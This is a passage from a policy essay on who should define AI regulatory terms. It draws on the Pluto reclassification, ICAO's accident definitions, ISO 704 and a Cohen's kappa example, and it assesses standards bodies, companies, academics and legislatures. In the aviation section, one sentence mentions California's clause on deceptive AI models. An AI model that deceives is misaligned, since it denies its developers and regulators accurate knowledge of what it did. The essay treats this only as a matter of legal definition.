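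Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*, replies that anyone who drops the disputed criterion must accept many other round bodies as planets, including Earth's moon. Brown discovered seven of the distant objects that would then become planets, so he is arguing against his own interest, which on Goldman's account makes him somewhat more credible.

The 2006 vote that reclassified Pluto shows that experts can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about a word. It also shows how a rushed procedure can damage a defensible result, since critics still dispute the vote 20 years later. But AI developers, unlike planets, can respond to a definition, for example by stopping training just below a compute threshold to avoid regulation. An institution that defines AI terms has to guard against this and keep developers' employees off its committee. The astronomers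 faced neither problem, and a bad choice would mainly have left many textbooks out of date.

### Accidents and incidents in aviation

Aviation is a closer comparison because its definitions have consequences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets them out in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. An "accident" kills or seriously injures someone, or leaves the aircraft missing or badly damaged. It must happen between the time the first person boards to fly and the time the last one gets off. An "incident" is any other event in the aircraft's operation that affects or could affect safety, so near misses count. A "serious incident" is one that very nearly became an accident.

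The annex specifies what counts as a "serious injury", for example one that requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury. A broken bone also counts, unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose. If turbulence throws a passenger against a seat and breaks her wrist, the flight has had an accident, even if the aircraft is undamaged, whereas a simple finger fracture would make it an incident. Investigators in Peru and Norway should classify the flight the same way without consulting each other.

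Investigators can classify a crash as an accident under Annex 13 before they know what went wrong, because the definition depends on the damage and not on anyone's intentions. Even a pilot who deliberately flies into a mountain has caused an accident. But under California's clause on deceptive models, a developer must first judge what its model did and how much more dangerous the model has become.

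A treaty can entitle an institution to define a term. The Chicago Convention obliges the state where a serious accident happens to investigate it. ICAO's Council can adopt or amend an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that can't or won't follow a standard may deviate from it but must notify ICAO of the difference.

Annex 13 requires each state to have an accident investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. Investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives, and the manufacturer's engineers can advise them. Investigators can therefore use the manufacturer's knowledge without letting the manufacturer decide what counts as an accident.

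The core of ICAO's definition of an accident has changed little in decades, so researchers can compare accident rates over time. ICAO has mostly added to it, for instance by extending it to unmanned aircraft in 2010.

Investigators who share definitions can still disagree about what caused an accident. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, American investigators attributed the crash to the co-pilot's actions, while Egyptian officials blamed a mechanical fault. But nobody disputed that an accident had happened or that someone had to investigate it.

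AI lacks several of the conditions that make this possible in aviation. A flight has a beginning and an end, and a crash usually leaves wreckage that a government can seize, whereas a model can run in millions of conversations at once, the harm may build up over months, and the developer often holds the only records. Governments also had strong reasons to cooperate on aviation, because their aircraft had to land in each other's countries, but they can use foreign AI models without any such agreement. Stable wording would have both benefits and drawbacks for AI, which changes much faster than aircraft do.

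The easiest part to transfer is the structure, in which a narrow category triggers the heaviest duties and a broad one collects warnings. AI companies would also worry less about reporting trivial events if near-miss reports went to a body that couldn't penalise anyone for their contents.

### Five tests

These theories and comparisons suggest five questions to ask about any institution that defines a term:

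1. **Relevant knowledge.** Do the people who wrote the definition understand what it covers and whom it affects?
2. **Independence.** Could the parties it binds have controlled the wording?
3. **Open procedure.** Can outsiders see the drafts, object in time and learn why the text changed?
4. **Repeatability.** Do different people who apply the definition to the same case get the same result?
5. **A rule for revision.** Is it clear who may change the definition, on what evidence and with how much notice?

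The answers to these five questions give outsiders grounds to trust a definition, but they don't make it binding. A university could do well on all five and still have no right to fine anyone, and a legislature may validly enact a definition that does badly on most of them.

Knowledge and independence often conflict, because the people who know a model best usually work for its developer. Annex 13 deals with this by letting manufacturers advise but leaving the decisions to investigators. A definition must also be neither so easy to change that the parties it binds can escape it, as critics feared when Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold, nor so hard to change that it ends up measuring the wrong thing.

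Repeatability is the easiest of the five to check in advance. ISO 704, the international standard on terminology work, contains criteria that help. Sun and colleagues drew on it and on research on legal drafting when they developed their own definitions. Under ISO 704, a good definition usually names the broader class that a thing belongs to and then the features that set it apart. It should not be too broad, too narrow, or circular. It should describe what the thing is rather than what it isn't, unless the absence of a feature is what matters. A reader should also be able to replace the term with its definition without changing the meaning of the sentence.

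California's definition of "frontier model" does well by these criteria. It gives a broader class, "foundation model", and a distinguishing feature, training with more than 10^26 operations. The draft European standard does worse with "acceptable risk", which it defines, almost circularly, as risk that society accepts. The astronomers created a different problem when they decided that a "dwarf planet" is not a kind of planet, because the name suggests that it is.

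But readers can disagree about how to apply a definition that satisfies ISO 704. "A model that can significantly help threat actors" names a class and a distinguishing feature, and it isn't circular. Readers will still disagree about which models it covers because of the word "significantly". The only way to find out how much they disagree is to have them classify the same cases.

Say two officials each read 100 reports and mark 10 as critical incidents. They agree on five of those, and on 85 reports that neither marks. Their 90% agreement sounds impressive, but two people who each marked 10 reports at random would agree on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

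kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.44, half of the incidents that one official would report to the governor would go unreported if the other official were on duty. A legislature could run such an exercise in a week, before passing a law.

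A repeatable definition can also be a bad one, like the $100 billion profit test for AGI.

### What each institution can claim

Standards bodies can claim the most experience. They bring together specialists from many countries, follow written procedures and know how to draft definitions. But large companies can afford to send more people, as the evidence on the EU's committee suggests, and members who can't agree may settle on wording that leaves the hard decision to whoever applies it. Defenders can reply that a public authority still has to accept the text before it has legal effect, and that the European Commission did reject ISO's approach to risk. That reply is fair where the authority has enough staff to read the standard critically, but it doesn't apply to standards that companies adopt on their own.

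The case for letting national institutes define terms rests on delegation. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni recall Scharpf's observation that all advanced democracies justifiably delegate some decisions to unelected bodies, including central banks and technical agencies. An institute that tests models itself has the relevant knowledge and no product to sell. But it usually needs the developers' permission to test, and a minister can narrow its remit or change its name. Ministers have less control over a central bank because a law typically protects its mandate and its governor's term. Parliaments could give the institutes similar protection and a right of access to models. Without these, the institutes have a weaker claim to independence than central banks do.

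Companies have first-hand knowledge that nobody else can match, and they can correct a mistake in weeks. This gives them a strong claim to be consulted. Their claim to decide is weak, because most of these definitions are supposed to constrain them, and the cancer drug studies show how closely favourable conclusions can track a sponsor's interest. A company might answer that it sometimes acts against its interest, as Anthropic did when it declared its threshold for AI research crossed. Such an admission deserves more trust than a reassurance, but trusting that particular statement doesn't justify letting the company write the rule.

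Academic definitions have the advantage that nobody has to accept them, so researchers can propose competing versions, criticise each other in public and drop the ones that fail. That freedom also means they may never agree, and many AI researchers have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access. They also have no mandate from the people a law would affect. These objections would be serious if researchers claimed the power to impose a definition, but most only want to offer one. Legislators can reasonably borrow their work if they check who funded it and whether it suits a legal purpose.

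Legislatures have the best answer to Scharpf's question about the duty to obey, because voters can remove legislators. Critics reply that few legislators understand the technology, that lobbyists fill the gap, and that the text is out of date by the time it passes. These problems occur, but a legislature can commission experts, publish successive drafts and require regular reviews, as California did in part. Giving expertise to an accountable body is easier than making a company or a committee of experts accountable to the public. The objection is most convincing against detailed numbers in a statute, which a regulator could update more quickly within limits the legislature sets.

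A head of government can give every agency the same vocabulary within days, which could be valuable in an emergency. Many also have their own electoral mandate. The danger is that one person can choose a term for its sound, without meaningful consultation. A poll of a president's own followers involves very little public participation, since people who dislike him are unlikely to vote in it. Defenders of an executive order that sets a term can fairly say that it governs only the executive branch and that the next president can reverse it. Those limits make the order acceptable as an instruction about wording in official documents. It gives scientists and courts no reason to adopt the term, just as NASA's administrator could call Pluto a planet again on the agency's posters without changing how astronomers elsewhere classify it.

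### Whether one definition is enough

Pluralists doubt that each term needs a single best definition, which the argument has assumed so far. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 overview by Matthijs Maas, who distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes for defining AI. An engineer wants to know how a system works, a sociologist how it affects people, and a regulator who has which duties. AI researchers and policymakers also define AI differently, and neither group is mistaken. A 2019 study that Sun and colleagues also cite found that researchers favour definitions based on technical function, while policymakers tend to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour.

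Both sides of the dispute over Pluto need a category, and they disagree mostly about who gets to call theirs "planet." A geologist who studies mountains and glaciers can sensibly group Pluto with Mars, because both are round worlds with complex surfaces. Someone who studies how the solar system formed has good reason to separate them.

Pluralism causes problems in regulation. A company can pick whichever definition suits it, and readers may assume that a word such as "evaluation" means more than the company intended. Sidhu and colleagues also argue that a field can function with several taxonomies of incidents much more easily than with several definitions.

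In aviation, Annex 13 provides separate terms, with boundaries that fit together, so that researchers who want every warning and governments that must decide when to send investigators don't have to share one meaning of "incident". An AI law could similarly use one term for events that a developer must report within days and another for near misses that researchers want to study. Each duty would still need a single definition, fixed before the event, so that a developer couldn't choose between definitions afterwards.
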